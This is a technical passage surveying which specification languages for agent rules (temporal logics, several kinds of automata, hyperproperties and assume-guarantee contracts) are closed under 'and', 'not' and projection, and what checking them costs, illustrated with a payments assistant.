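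Safety properties are closed under intersection, because all prefixes of a trace belong to Φ₁ and all belong to Φ₂ exactly when all belong to Φ₁ ∩ Φ₂. They are also closed under union, but requiring all prefixes to belong to Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂ can admit too many traces. For example, if Φ₁ contains the finite traces of odd length and Φ₂ those of even length, every prefix of every trace belongs to one of the two sets, yet no infinite trace has all its prefixes in the same set. Manna and Pnueli avoid this by first removing from each set every trace that has a prefix outside the set. If all prefixes of an infinite trace then lie in the union of the reduced sets, one reduced set must contain infinitely many of them. That set also contains every prefix of its members, so it contains all prefixes of the infinite trace.

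This argument works for any finite number of safety properties but not for infinitely many. "Someone authenticates within n steps" is a safety property for each number n. The union of these properties over all n is "someone eventually authenticates", which no finite prefix can violate.

Some safety properties have complements that are also safety properties. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) calls a property finitary if there is a horizon H such that traces with the same first H steps are either all accepted or all rejected. "Someone authenticates within ten steps" is finitary, and so is its complement, since both are settled after ten steps. The bank's rule is not finitary, because the first unauthenticated transfer can come arbitrarily late. Its complement, "a transfer takes place before any authentication", is therefore not a safety property,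 since a trace with no transfer or authentication so far can still satisfy or violate it.

Manna and Pnueli call any property built from safety properties with "and", "or" and "not" an obligation property. Unlike safety properties, obligation properties are closed under all three operations. Every obligation property is a finite intersection of properties of the form "safety or guarantee". The second half of the regulator's exception, B ∨ F report, has this form.

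If finite automata can recognise a rule, its complement is also omega-regular. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the standard theorem that Büchi automata are effectively closed under union, intersection and complement. A company could therefore let stakeholders write only safety rules and still check whether one rule implies another, as long as the checker uses Büchi automata internally.

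The complement that the checker builds need not be enforceable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that allows or blocks each tool call before it happens. Such a gate can enforce a non-empty property only if the property is a safety property and the gate can decide which prefixes are still acceptable. A gate can therefore enforce the bank's rule but not its complement, because blocking calls cannot make an unauthenticated transfer happen.

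### Rulebooks for programs

Each rule so far applies to one trace at a time. When an AI assistant submits a program, Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the harder task of deciding from the code whether the program may run, which depends on everything the program might do.

Each entry in a rulebook must come with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. Formally, a rulebook R covers a program p if V(R, p, c) = 1 for some certificate c, where V is a verifier that always halts. Such rulebooks describe exactly the computably enumerable sets. A set is computably enumerable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, although it may run for ever on a non-member. A rulebook gives us such a procedure because we can try one certificate after another until V accepts. Conversely, the number of steps that a procedure takes to accept a program can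 serve as that program's certificate.

The family of computably enumerable sets is closed under union and intersection. We can run the procedures for both sets in alternation and accept an input once either has accepted it, for the union, or once both have, for the intersection. But the family is not closed under complement. The set of programs that halt is computably enumerable, because we can run a program and accept it if it stops. If the set of programs that never halt were also computably enumerable, we could determine whether any given program halts by running both procedures in alternation, which no algorithm can do.

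Pérez-Acle applies this to the rule "never perform the forbidden operation". Finite evidence can confirm every violation, since the number of steps until the operation occurs is a certificate, but it can't confirm that every compliant program complies. For any computation, there is a program that runs it without any visible action, then performs the forbidden operation if the computation stops. This program complies exactly when the computation never stops, so a rulebook that covered exactly the compliant programs would also certify every computation that never stops, which is impossible. An exact rulebook of prohibitions therefore exists, but every permissive rulebook that covers no unsafe program leaves out some safe ones.

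He also considers two rules for which neither side has an exact rulebook. One is confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. Two sequences that agree so far may still diverge, and if one is shorter, that run may only be slower. The other is responsiveness, which requires an answer to every input. A finite record can't cover infinitely many inputs or show that an answer will never come.

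Pérez-Acle then asks which more powerful kinds of description would work. In the table, "yes" means that both the compliant and the violating programs have an exact description. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts, and the stronger oracle does the same for programs that can use the first.

| Kind of description | Never perform the forbidden operation | Confidentiality | Responsiveness |
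|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebooks with checkable certificates | no | no | no |
| Programs that always halt with a verdict | no | no | no |
| Checkable rules combined with "and", "or" and "not" | yes | no | no |
| Formulas of ordinary arithmetic | yes | yes | yes |
| Always-halting programs with a halting oracle | yes | no | no |
| Always-halting programs with the stronger oracle | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite-state models instead of arbitrary programs | yes | yes | yes |

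Adding "not" to the checkable rules lets the language describe the compliant programs exactly, as "not a violating program". But a program satisfies this new rule only when no certificate of violation exists, which no finite search can establish in general. The language is now closed under complement, but its rules are no longer guaranteed to be checkable by a machine. The formulas of arithmetic can describe all three rules, but they also lack a checking procedure.

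The impossibility results assume that the assistant can write any program, with no limit on running time or memory. They don't show that a finite-state specification language isn't closed under complement. The bank's rule has a complement in LTL, and an algorithm can compute the corresponding automaton. The set of all programs that obey such a rule on every run, however, has no checkable rulebook.

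This obstacle doesn't arise if the programs are also finite-state. A deterministic program with m bits of memory, including its current position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ configurations. If it hasn't performed the forbidden operation within 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier configuration and will repeat the same steps for ever.

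## Which temporal logics are closed under what, and at what cost?

LTL is closed under "and", "or" and "not", but not under projection, which matters when a rule refers to something the record leaves out.

### Hiding a variable in LTL

Suppose the payments assistant runs on two servers that take alternate steps. The first server takes step 0, and it must write a log entry at each of its steps. Let h mean that the first server is active and p that a log entry appears. The rule is

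h ∧ G(h → X ¬h) ∧ G(¬h → X h) ∧ G(h → p)

If the record doesn't show which server was active, projecting h away leaves the rule "p holds at every even step". Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that no LTL formula over p alone expresses this rule. The obvious attempt, p ∧ G(p → XX p), is too strict because if the second server logs something at step 1, the formula also requires entries at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

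Every other attempt fails too. Let wᵢ be the trace in which p holds for i steps, fails once, and then holds forever. The failure comes at step i, so wᵢ obeys the rule exactly when i is odd. But a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on every wᵢ with i > n, so it can't distinguish wₙ₊₁ from wₙ₊₂, even though only one of them obeys the rule.

The claim about n holds for p, because p is true at the start of every wᵢ with i > 0, and "not" and "or" preserve it. X φ has the same value on wᵢ as φ has on wᵢ₋₁, and φ has one fewer X. The remaining case is φ U ψ, where φ and ψ each have the same value on wᵢ and wᵢ₊₁. Removing the first step of wᵢ₊₁ gives wᵢ.

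- If wᵢ satisfies φ U ψ, it satisfies ψ or φ. In the first case wᵢ₊₁ also satisfies ψ. In the second, wᵢ₊₁ satisfies φ at its first step and φ U ψ from its second.
- If wᵢ₊₁ satisfies φ U ψ, either it satisfies ψ at once, and then so does wᵢ, or φ U ψ holds from its second step, where the remaining trace is wᵢ.

Two extensions of LTL gain closure under projection because each expresses exactly the omega-regular properties, which are closed under it. Quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL) adds "for some values of h" to the grammar. Linear dynamic logic adds regular expressions, so that [(true; true)*] p means "after any even number of steps, p holds".

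### Sessions that end

In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi studied both logics over finite traces. Finite-trace LTL is again closed under "and", "or" and "not" but not under projection. The proof above still works if each wᵢ stops right after the failure. Finite-trace linear dynamic logic expresses exactly what finite automata recognise, so it is closed under all four operations. The extra expressiveness doesn't make it harder to check whether one rule implies another. In both logics this check is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the formulas, though it may still take exponential time.

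### Deterministic Büchi automata

Every finite automaton over finite traces has a deterministic equivalent, in which each trace has at most one run. Some Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent, and deterministic Büchi automata are not closed under complement.

Let a mean that a log entry appears. A deterministic Büchi automaton with two states recognises "infinitely many a" by entering its accepting state at every a and its other state at every step without one. The complement is "finitely many a".

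Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton D recognised this complement. A trace with one a followed forever by steps without a contains finitely many a's, so D must reach an accepting state after finitely many of those steps. At that point, insert a second a and continue forever without a. This trace also contains finitely many a's, so D must reach an accepting state again after the second a. Because D is deterministic, the insertion doesn't change the earlier part of its run. Repeating this forever produces a trace with infinitely many a's on which D visits accepting states infinitely often, so D accepts a trace it should reject.

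A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognise "only finitely many a" by guessing the moment after the last a. Alur and Dill (1994) draw a two-state version in *A theory of timed automata*. If a hidden variable h marks the guessed moment, a deterministic automaton can verify the guess, since it only has to check that h occurs and that no a follows. Projecting h away gives "only finitely many a", which no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises, so deterministic Büchi automata are not closed under projection either.

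Deterministic Büchi automata are still useful for writing rules. Checking whether all of another automaton's traces obey such a rule takes only polynomial time, because a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with twice as many states recognises the rule's complement. If the complement must also be deterministic, Muller automata can be used instead. A Muller automaton lists sets of states and accepts a run if the states the run visits infinitely often form one of those sets. Deterministic Muller automata recognise all omega-regular properties. One that has a run on every trace can be complemented by replacing its list with all the sets of states that were not on it.

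### The cost of "and" and "not" for automata

Running k automata side by side multiplies their state counts, so ten rules with a two-state automaton each give 1,024 joint states. If several of the automata are Büchi automata with non-accepting states, the joint automaton also has to track which of them must next reach an accepting state, which multiplies the total by at most k.

Complementing a nondeterministic automaton usually takes more states. Over finite traces, the complement tracks the set of states that the original could be in, and accepts if none of those states is accepting. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ such sets. *Lower Bounds for Complementation of ω-Automata Via the Full Automata Technique* (Yan, 2008) proves that for some automata the complement needs all 2ⁿ states. Let every state of the original be both initial and accepting, and for each set T of states let there be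 a step "keep T" that ends every run outside T and leaves the others where they are. "Keep T" followed by "keep everything except T" ends all runs, so the complement must accept this trace. Suppose the complement reached the same state after "keep T₁" as after "keep T₂", where T₁ contains a state s that T₂ lacks. It would then also accept "keep T₁" followed by "keep everything except T₂". But the original accepts that trace, because its run in s survives both steps.

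Over infinite traces, complementation requires tracking more than the set of states reached so far. The complement of a Büchi automaton must check that every run of the original visits accepting states only finitely often, and the set of reached states doesn't show whether any single run keeps returning to accepting ones. *Büchi complementation made tight* (Schewe, 2009) builds on a method that also guesses a whole-number rank for each reached state. Ranks never rise along a run, and accepting states may only have even ranks, so a run that settles on an odd rank no longer visits accepting states. The complement requires every run to eventually settle on an odd rank. For an automaton with n states, the number of possible rank assignments grows much faster than 2ⁿ.

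Yan proved that this growth is unavoidable. For some Büchi automata with n states, every complement has at least L(n) states, where L(n) grows roughly like (0.76n)ⁿ. L(n) is the largest number, over all choices of m, of ways to give n − 1 states ranks from 0 to 2m − 1 so that every odd rank occurs. For n = 5, the maximum is at m = 2, where the count is 4⁴ − 2·3⁴ + 2⁴ = 110. The approximation (0.76n)ⁿ is meant only for large n, and would give about 792 here. Schewe's construction produces complements whose size exceeds L(n) by at most a factor proportional to n².

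| States in the original | Complement of a deterministic Büchi automaton, at most | Complement of a finite-trace automaton, worst case | Complement of a Büchi automaton, worst case at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 110 |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | 13,080 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 49,974,120 |

Yan's difficult automata need only seven kinds of step, and three yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish eight. A company whose agents run in sessions that end therefore has a practical reason to interpret its rules over finite traces. In practice, though, complements are often much smaller than the worst case. *Reducing (to) the Ranks* (Lengál, 2020) removes unnecessary states from Schewe's construction, and in many cases on a large benchmark it obtained a smaller complement than the other leading tools.

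LTL avoids most of this growth in states if a tool negates the formula before translating it into an automaton. A formula of length ℓ and its negation each translate into a Büchi automaton with roughly 2^ℓ states at worst. If the tool instead translates the formula and then complements the automaton, the n in Yan's bound may be about 2^ℓ. Rules should therefore stay as formulas until every negation has been applied.

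Projection can remove this option. It erases the hidden variable from the automaton's transitions, which adds no states but usually makes the automaton nondeterministic. The result may have no equivalent LTL formula to negate. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, face this problem when they need a rule to hold for all values of a hidden variable instead of some. This requires complementing, projecting and complementing again, which is exponential in the worst case. They instead use approximations that stay inside GR(1), a fragment of LTL.

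### Rules with deadlines

The traces so far record the order of events but not their times. In Alur and Dill's timed automata, each event has a real-valued time, and the automaton has finitely many clocks. A transition can reset a clock to zero or require its value to lie within given bounds. Timed automata are closed under "and" and "or". To combine two, an algorithm pairs their states and keeps both sets of clocks.

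Timed automata are not closed under complement. Suppose a fraud team treats two transfers exactly 60 seconds apart as a sign of a malicious script. A timed automaton with one clock can recognise this pattern by guessing the first transfer, resetting the clock and checking that it reads 60 at a later transfer. But no timed automaton recognises the traces without the pattern, so the team can't state the prohibition in the same language. Such an automaton would have to time every transfer of the past minute, and because time is continuous, a minute can contain any number of transfers.

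Alur and Dill's proof that closure fails uses the problem of checking inclusion. They first show that no algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton accepts every timed trace. Consider a program with two counters. A trace can encode one of its computations by placing the jth configuration between times j and j + 1, with one event for the current instruction and, for each counter, as many events of a separate kind as the counter's value. If an instruction leaves a counter unchanged, each of that counter's events must have a copy exactly one time unit later. A timed automaton can't check all the copies, but it can accept every trace that contains a mistake, by guessing where the mistake is and timing it with a clock. It can also accept every trace in which the program returns to its first instruction only finitely often. An automaton that accepts just these two kinds of trace accepts all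 traces exactly when no computation returns to the first instruction infinitely often, which no algorithm can decide.

An algorithm for inclusion could decide whether an automaton accepts all traces, by checking whether it accepts every trace that an unrestricted automaton accepts. Inclusion is therefore undecidable too. No program can even confirm every case in which inclusion fails.

If timed automata were closed under complement, a program could detect every case where A₁ does not lie inside A₂. It would go through all timed automata B, looking for one that shares a trace with A₁ but none with A₂. It could check each B because an algorithm can test whether a timed automaton accepts any trace. Whenever inclusion fails, the complement of A₂ would be such a B, so the search would succeed. No such program exists, so timed automata are not closed under complement. This argument needs the complement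 only to exist, so it rules out closure itself and not just effective closure.

Many ordinary deadlines avoid the problem. For "every transfer is logged within 3 seconds", one clock is enough, because a log entry covers all outstanding transfers at once. The automaton starts the clock at the first outstanding transfer and requires a log entry before the clock passes 3. This automaton is deterministic, and deterministic timed automata with Muller's acceptance condition are closed under "and", "or" and "not". An algorithm can check whether any timed automaton obeys such a rule. The problem arises when the rule itself needs a nondeterministic timed automaton.

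Rounding times to whole seconds also restores closure, because ordinary finite automata can then count the seconds. But the automata can be very large. To forbid transfers exactly 60 seconds apart, a deterministic automaton has to record which of the last 60 seconds contained a transfer, which takes at least 2⁶⁰ states.

### Clocks tied to events

*Event-clock automata* (Alur, Fix and Henzinger, 1999) recovers closure under complement by restricting how automata use clocks. Each kind of event has one clock that shows the time since its last occurrence and another that shows the time until its next one. The automaton can read these clocks but can't reset them. To express the regulator's deadline, it checks at each transfer that the time until the next log entry is at most 3 seconds.

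All runs of an event-clock automaton on the same trace have the same clock values, whereas runs of an ordinary timed automaton may reset a clock at different times. The construction for finite traces, which tracks the set of reachable states, therefore works for event-clock automata but not for timed automata in general. It makes an automaton with n states deterministic using at most 2ⁿ states and no additional clocks. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states then gives the complement. Checking whether an event-clock automaton accepts every trace that a given timed automaton accepts is in PSPACE.

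The restriction excludes some useful rules. No event-clock automaton can require the third of three identical events to come exactly one second after the first, because the clocks only measure the gaps between neighbouring events. A rate limit such as "at most two transfers in any minute" can't be expressed for the same reason. Alur and colleagues point out that adding a clock for the second-to-last occurrence of an event would preserve closure, so a language designer could add one for rate limits.

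Event-clock automata are not closed under projection. Suppose two transfers in each trace carry a flag, and an event-clock automaton checks that these two are exactly 60 seconds apart. Hiding the flag leaves the property "some two transfers are exactly 60 seconds apart". Event-clock automata are closed under complement, so if one recognised this property, another would recognise its complement, but not even an unrestricted timed automaton can recognise that complement.

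### Metric and signal temporal logic

Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators of LTL. The regulator's deadline becomes G(transfer → F_[0,3] log). As in LTL, negating a formula adds one symbol, and the logic is not closed under projection. Projection fails because the intervals don't help distinguish even steps from odd ones when all the steps of a trace fall within a very short time.

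Metric Temporal Logic is closed under complement, unlike timed automata, but its formulas are hard to check. Over infinite traces with real-valued times, no algorithm can decide whether one formula implies another. The question is decidable over finite traces, as *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* proves, but the running time is not bounded by any primitive recursive function, so it can exceed even a tower of exponentials whose height is the length of the formula.

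The undecidability depends on exact delays. Alur, Tomás Feder and Henzinger showed in 1996 that implication is decidable over infinite traces too if no interval consists of a single point. This restriction allows "within 3 seconds" but rules out "exactly 3 seconds later", which few regulators would need.

Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to quantities that vary continuously. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the logic's basic formulas are thresholds on a signal, and it can give not only a yes or no but also a number, called robustness, that measures how clearly a signal satisfies or violates a formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the rules for calculating robustness: the robustness of v ≤ c is c − v, "and" takes the smaller of two values,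 "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign.

For example, a transfer of 480 euros satisfies "at most 500" with robustness 20 and "at least 100" with robustness 380. It therefore satisfies the merged rule with robustness 20 and violates the rule's negation, which has robustness −20. When a case lies exactly on a threshold, the sign of the robustness doesn't show whether the rule is satisfied. A transfer of 500 euros satisfies "at most 500" and violates its negation, but both have robustness 0.

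### Rules that compare several runs

Some requirements concern more than one trace. Suppose the bank must treat customers equally, so that two sessions with the same requests receive the same decisions whatever the customers' nationality. No property in the sense used so far, a set of allowed traces, can express this. Let t₁ be a session in which the assistant approves a citizen's request, and t₂ one in which it refuses a foreigner's identical request. A system that only ever produces t₁ meets the requirement, and so does one that only ever produces t₂, so the set would have to contain both traces. A system that produces both would then comply, although it discriminates.

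Requirements on whole sets of traces are called hyperproperties. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL to express them. A formula begins with quantifiers over the system's traces, "for all" (∀) or "for some" (∃), and continues with an LTL formula whose facts carry the name of a trace. Equal treatment becomes

∀π ∀π′. (approve_π ↔ approve_π′) W ¬(request_π ↔ request_π′)

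So in any two sessions, the approvals match at least until the requests first differ. Confidentiality has the same form, with the assistant's messages in place of the approvals.

HyperLTL is closed under "and", "or" and "not". Joining two formulas only requires giving their traces different names. Moving a negation inward swaps ∀ and ∃. Clarkson and colleagues use negation to specify a limit on how much a deterministic program reveals. The program leaks at most n bits if no set of 2ⁿ + 1 runs has the same public input and pairwise different public outputs. A limit of 10 bits therefore needs 1,025 quantifiers.

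The order of the quantifiers determines whether an algorithm can compare two rules. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) tests whether A implies B by looking for a set of traces that satisfies A ∧ ¬B. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) showed that such a search is decidable if every ∃ comes before every ∀, although the memory needed may grow exponentially. The search is undecidable in general if an ∃ follows a ∀.

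If A and B both use only ∀, as equal treatment does, then ¬B uses only ∃ and its quantifiers can go first, so whether A implies B is decidable. Generalized noninterference, a form of confidentiality for systems that make random choices, has the pattern ∀∀∃. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public behaviour of the other. An algorithm can always decide whether a rule with only ∀ implies generalized noninterference, because the latter's negation has the pattern ∃∃∀. Whether generalized noninterference implies such a rule falls into the undecidable class. Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool can still prove some implications in this class by translating them into first-order logic, but it may run forever on others.

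Checking a finite-state system against a HyperLTL formula is always decidable. An algorithm handles ∃ by projecting a trace away, and ∀ by complementing, projecting and complementing again. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind need no complement between them, but each switch between ∀ and ∃ needs one, which can add another exponential to the complexity. *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (2025) accordingly lists the problem as complete for the complexity class TOWER. Equal treatment has no such switch, so it is among the easier cases to check.

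On a system with a single trace, a HyperLTL formula is equivalent to an LTL formula, so Wolper's example shows that HyperLTL isn't closed under projection. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) describes HyperQPTL, which extends HyperLTL with quantifiers over facts, as QPTL does for LTL.

### Closure and cost by language

All the languages in the table are also closed under "or". The letter n stands for the number of states in an automaton. The last column shows how hard it is to decide whether one rule implies another.

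| Language | "And" | "Not" | Projection | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | yes, lengths add | yes, one symbol | no | PSPACE |
| LTL on finite traces | yes, lengths add | yes, one symbol | no | PSPACE |
| Linear dynamic logic on finite traces | yes, lengths add | yes, one symbol | yes, by way of an automaton | PSPACE |
| Finite automata on finite traces | yes, states multiply | yes, up to 2ⁿ states | yes, no new states | PSPACE |
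| Büchi automata | yes, states multiply | yes, roughly (0.76n)ⁿ states at worst | yes, no new states | PSPACE |
| Deterministic Büchi automata | yes, states multiply | no | no | polynomial time |
| Timed automata | yes, states multiply | no | yes, no new states | undecidable |
| Event-clock automata | yes, states multiply | yes, up to 2ⁿ states | no | PSPACE |
| Metric temporal logic | yes, lengths add | yes, one symbol | no | undecidable; decidable on finite traces or without exact delays |
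| Signal temporal logic | yes, lengths add | yes, one symbol | no | undecidable in general |
| HyperLTL | yes, lengths add | yes, quantifiers switch | no | undecidable in general; exponential memory if both rules use only ∀ |

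## What does composing specifications require?

Composing specifications means deriving a rule for a whole system from rules for its parts, whereas merging combines several parties' rules for the same system. The parts may be tasks that one agent does in turn, or components that run at the same time.

### One task after another

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) introduced SPECTRL, a language for setting tasks for a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to earn reward. The paper's compiler turns a specification into a task monitor, which tracks how much of the task the agent has completed and rewards progress. The agent also sees the monitor's state, so it can learn tasks in which the right action depends on what it has already done.

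Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, give the grammar:

φ ::= achieve b | φ ensuring b | φ ; φ | φ or φ

Here b is a condition on a single state, which may combine basic conditions with "and" and "or". "Achieve b" means that some state satisfies b. "φ ensuring b" means that the trace satisfies φ and that b holds throughout. "φ₁; φ₂" means that a first part of the trace satisfies φ₁ and the rest satisfies φ₂. A session with the payments assistant could be:

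(achieve auth ensuring no-transfer); achieve transfer; achieve log

The condition *no-transfer* has to be a basic condition of its own, because the grammar has no "not".

The grammar has sequencing and choice, but it can't join two whole specifications with "and" or negate one. The properties it can express are still closed under intersection. To require both "achieve a" and "achieve b", a user can write "(achieve a; achieve b) or (achieve b; achieve a) or achieve (a and b)". Any two specifications can be combined this way, because each is equivalent to a choice between finite sequences of phases of the form "achieve b ensuring c", and the phases of two sequences can overlap or follow one another in only finitely many ways. However, the combined specification can be very long. Ten errands in any order give 10! = 3,628,800 sequences, even if no two errands can happen at once.

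Graphs are more compact. Every SPECTRL specification has an equivalent directed graph without cycles, in which each edge is a subtask. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) trains agents on the edges of such graphs. When several agents each have a specification, Jothimurugan and colleagues build a product graph outside the language. Each vertex records how far every agent has got, and at least one agent advances along each edge. For ten errands this graph has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vertices. A product graph doesn't guarantee that the agents can succeed. In one example, no run satisfies both specifications because one requires a black car to cross an intersection before a green car, and the other requires the green car to cross first.

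SPECTRL is not closed under complement. It can express "two consecutive steps both contain a transfer" with two phases of the form "achieve transfer ensuring transfer", plus optional unrestricted phases before and after. It can't express the negation, "no two consecutive steps both contain a transfer". If a SPECTRL specification accepts a trace, it also accepts that trace with one step repeated, because the extra step can belong to the same phase as the original. A specification that allows a single transfer therefore also allows two in a row.

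### Contracts for components that run together

If two components run side by side and each must obey its rule unconditionally, the rule for the whole is the intersection of the two rules. But most components can obey their rules only in certain environments. In an assume-guarantee contract (a, g), the assumption a describes the environment in which the component has to work, and g is what the component guarantees there.

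Suppose the payments assistant consists of a login service and a payment module:

- The login service assumes that nobody has stolen the customer's phone (p), and guarantees that only the account holder can authenticate (q).
- The payment module assumes that only the account holder can authenticate (r), and guarantees that money goes only where the account holder wants (s).

A component must meet its guarantee only when its assumption holds, so the login service guarantees only p → q. A contract is in canonical form if its guarantee includes this condition. In canonical form, the two contracts are (p, p → q) and (r, r → s). One contract refines another if its assumption is no stronger and its guarantee is no weaker.

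Incer (2024), in *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products*, gives formulas for combining two contracts (a, g) and (a′, g′) in canonical form:

- conjunction: (a ∨ a′, g ∧ g′)
- merging: (a ∧ a′, (a ∧ a′) → (g ∧ g′))
- composition: ((g ∧ g′) → (a ∧ a′), g ∧ g′)

For (p, p → q) and (r, r → s), they give:

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | p ∨ r | (p → q) ∧ (r → s) |
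| Merging | p ∧ r | (p ∧ r) → (q ∧ s) |
| Composition | (p ∧ r) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬s) | (p → q) ∧ (r → s) |

### Two contracts for one component

Conjunction and merging both combine contracts for the same component. Suppose the bank and the regulator each write a contract for the whole assistant. Under conjunction, each guarantee applies whenever its own assumption holds. Under merging, neither guarantee applies unless both assumptions hold. If the regulator's contract assumes that the log server is reachable, then under merging a server failure would release the assistant from the bank's guarantee as well as the regulator's. Conjunction therefore suits stakeholders who don't want their guarantees to depend on one another's assumptions.

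*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) gives an example with a control unit and a monitoring unit. The first contract describes the normal output and assumes that the control unit works. The second rules out one dangerous output and assumes that the monitoring unit works. Their conjunction assumes only that at least one unit works. If the contracts were merged instead, the result would assume that both units work. The second contract would then add nothing, because the normal output is never dangerous.

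Two contracts for one component can also be unrealizable together, even when each is realizable alone. If one forbids approving a certain request and the other forbids refusing it, a component that must either approve or refuse cannot satisfy both.

### Contracts for different components

Composition gives the contract for a system made of two components. That contract's assumption comes from a principle that *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) credits to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport: the environment, together with a correct implementation of either component, must satisfy the other component's assumption. If e describes the environment, then e ∧ g must imply a′, and e ∧ g′ must imply a. The weakest such e is (g → a′) ∧ (g′ → a). For contracts in canonical form, this equals the assumption in the composition formula.

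Composition's assumption is weaker than merging's but stronger than conjunction's. In the example, merging's assumption, p ∧ r, implies composition's, which implies conjunction's, p ∨ r. The terms p ∧ ¬q and r ∧ ¬s cover traces on which a component has broken its own contract, which the environment isn't responsible for.

Composition is useful when one component guarantees what another assumes. Here the login service guarantees exactly what the payment module assumes, so r is the same property as q. The composed contract then assumes p ∨ (q ∧ ¬s) and guarantees (p → q) ∧ (q → s). The customer doesn't care about q, which is internal to the assistant. Benveniste and colleagues hide such a variable by requiring the assumption to hold for every value of the variable and the guarantee to hold for at least one. This leaves the contract (p, p → s), which means that if nobody has stolen the phone,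 money goes only where the account holder wants.

Composing circular promises doesn't make them unconditional. Suppose one agent promises q if p holds, and another promises p if q holds. Their composition guarantees only that p and q are both true or both false, so it doesn't guarantee either one.

Composition distributes over conjunction, so a company can conjoin the bank's and the regulator's contracts for each component and compose the components in either order. Incer and colleagues show that the order does matter when contracts are merged instead of conjoined, because composition does not distribute over merging.

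### Where contracts need "not"

The formulas for merging and composition both contain an implication, and x → y means ¬x ∨ y, so composing contracts can require complements even if no stakeholder ever writes "not". Incer therefore requires the language for assumptions and guarantees to be Boolean, that is, closed under "and", "or" and "not".

Conjunction also needs a complement, though its formula doesn't show one, because the formula starts from contracts in canonical form and putting a contract into that form takes a complement. Suppose the contracts are (p, q) and (r, s), where the guarantees q and s leave their assumptions implicit. Merging them needs only "and" and gives (p ∧ r, q ∧ s). Under conjunction, the assumption becomes p ∨ r, which no longer shows which guarantee applies when, so the guarantee has to include p → q and r → s explicitly.

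Benveniste and colleagues warned about complements in 2007. They wanted contracts to cover hybrid automata, which add continuously changing quantities to finite automata and are not closed under complement. They also wrote that no class of models beyond deterministic automata is closed under complement. This claim is too strong, since Büchi automata are closed under complement, but timed automata, like hybrid automata, are not.

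One suggested workaround for a language that can't express the complement of every property is to write either the property or its complement, whichever the language can express. This doesn't solve the problem for composition, which needs both. Another suggestion is to leave contracts out of canonical form, which avoids some complements.

The last suggestion is to pair each property with an approximate complement. A component M meets a contract (a, g) if no trace belongs to all three of M, a and ¬g. If the substitute for ¬g contains all of ¬g plus some extra traces, finding no shared trace still proves that M meets the contract. If it contains only some of ¬g, finding a shared trace still proves that M breaks the contract. In both cases, the opposite result is inconclusive.

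### Composition without complement

Modal transition systems show that a language can have a useful theory of composition without being closed under complement. Each specification denotes a set of whole systems instead of a set of traces. A "must" transition is a step that every system in the set has to offer, and a "may" transition is a step that a system in the set can offer. All other steps are forbidden. For example, *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (Fahrenberg, 2022) specifies an email system that must receive and deliver messages and may check them in between.

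Plain modal transition systems are not closed under "and". Suppose the regulator requires the assistant to submit each payment for review, and the bank allows two kinds of review, one that ends with a person's signature and one that ends with a second model's report. The joint specification has to require at least one of two transitions to different states. A plain "must" transition can't express this, because it leads to only one state. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) therefore adds disjunctive "must" transitions, which require at least one of several transitions.

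With this addition, the specifications are closed under "and" and "or". *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* (2014) constructs "and" by pairing the states of two specifications, and "or" by allowing either specification as the starting point. *Hennessy-Milner Logic with Greatest Fixed Points as a Complete Behavioural Specification Theory* (2013) also defines composition and an operation for finding missing components.

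Specifications of this kind with finitely many states are not closed under complement. One state is enough to specify that a system can never make a transfer. The complement consists of all systems that can make a transfer at some point. A specification with k states that expressed this complement would have to accept a system that takes 2ᵏ idle steps and then makes a transfer.

When D accepts a system, each state of the system matches some set of D's states. There are only 2ᵏ such sets, so two of the system's states before the transfer must match the same set. If we redirect the step that enters the later state to the earlier one, D still accepts the system because the matching still works, but the system now idles forever and never makes a transfer.

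### Finding the contract of a missing component

Developers often have a contract for the whole system and a component that covers part of it. The quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part. Let (a, g) be the contract for the whole and (a′, g′) the existing component's contract. The quotient is

(a ∧ g′, (a ∧ g′) → (g ∧ a′))

The missing component may rely on the system's environment and on the existing component's guarantee. It must provide the system's guarantee and whatever the existing component assumes. Expressing this requirement as an implication again requires a complement.

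*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that computes composition, quotient and merging. Its first version represents assumptions and guarantees as lists of linear inequalities that must all hold. Such lists are closed under conjunction ("and") but not negation ("not"), just as the numbers outside an interval don't form another interval. The exact result of an operation may therefore be impossible to express in the language.

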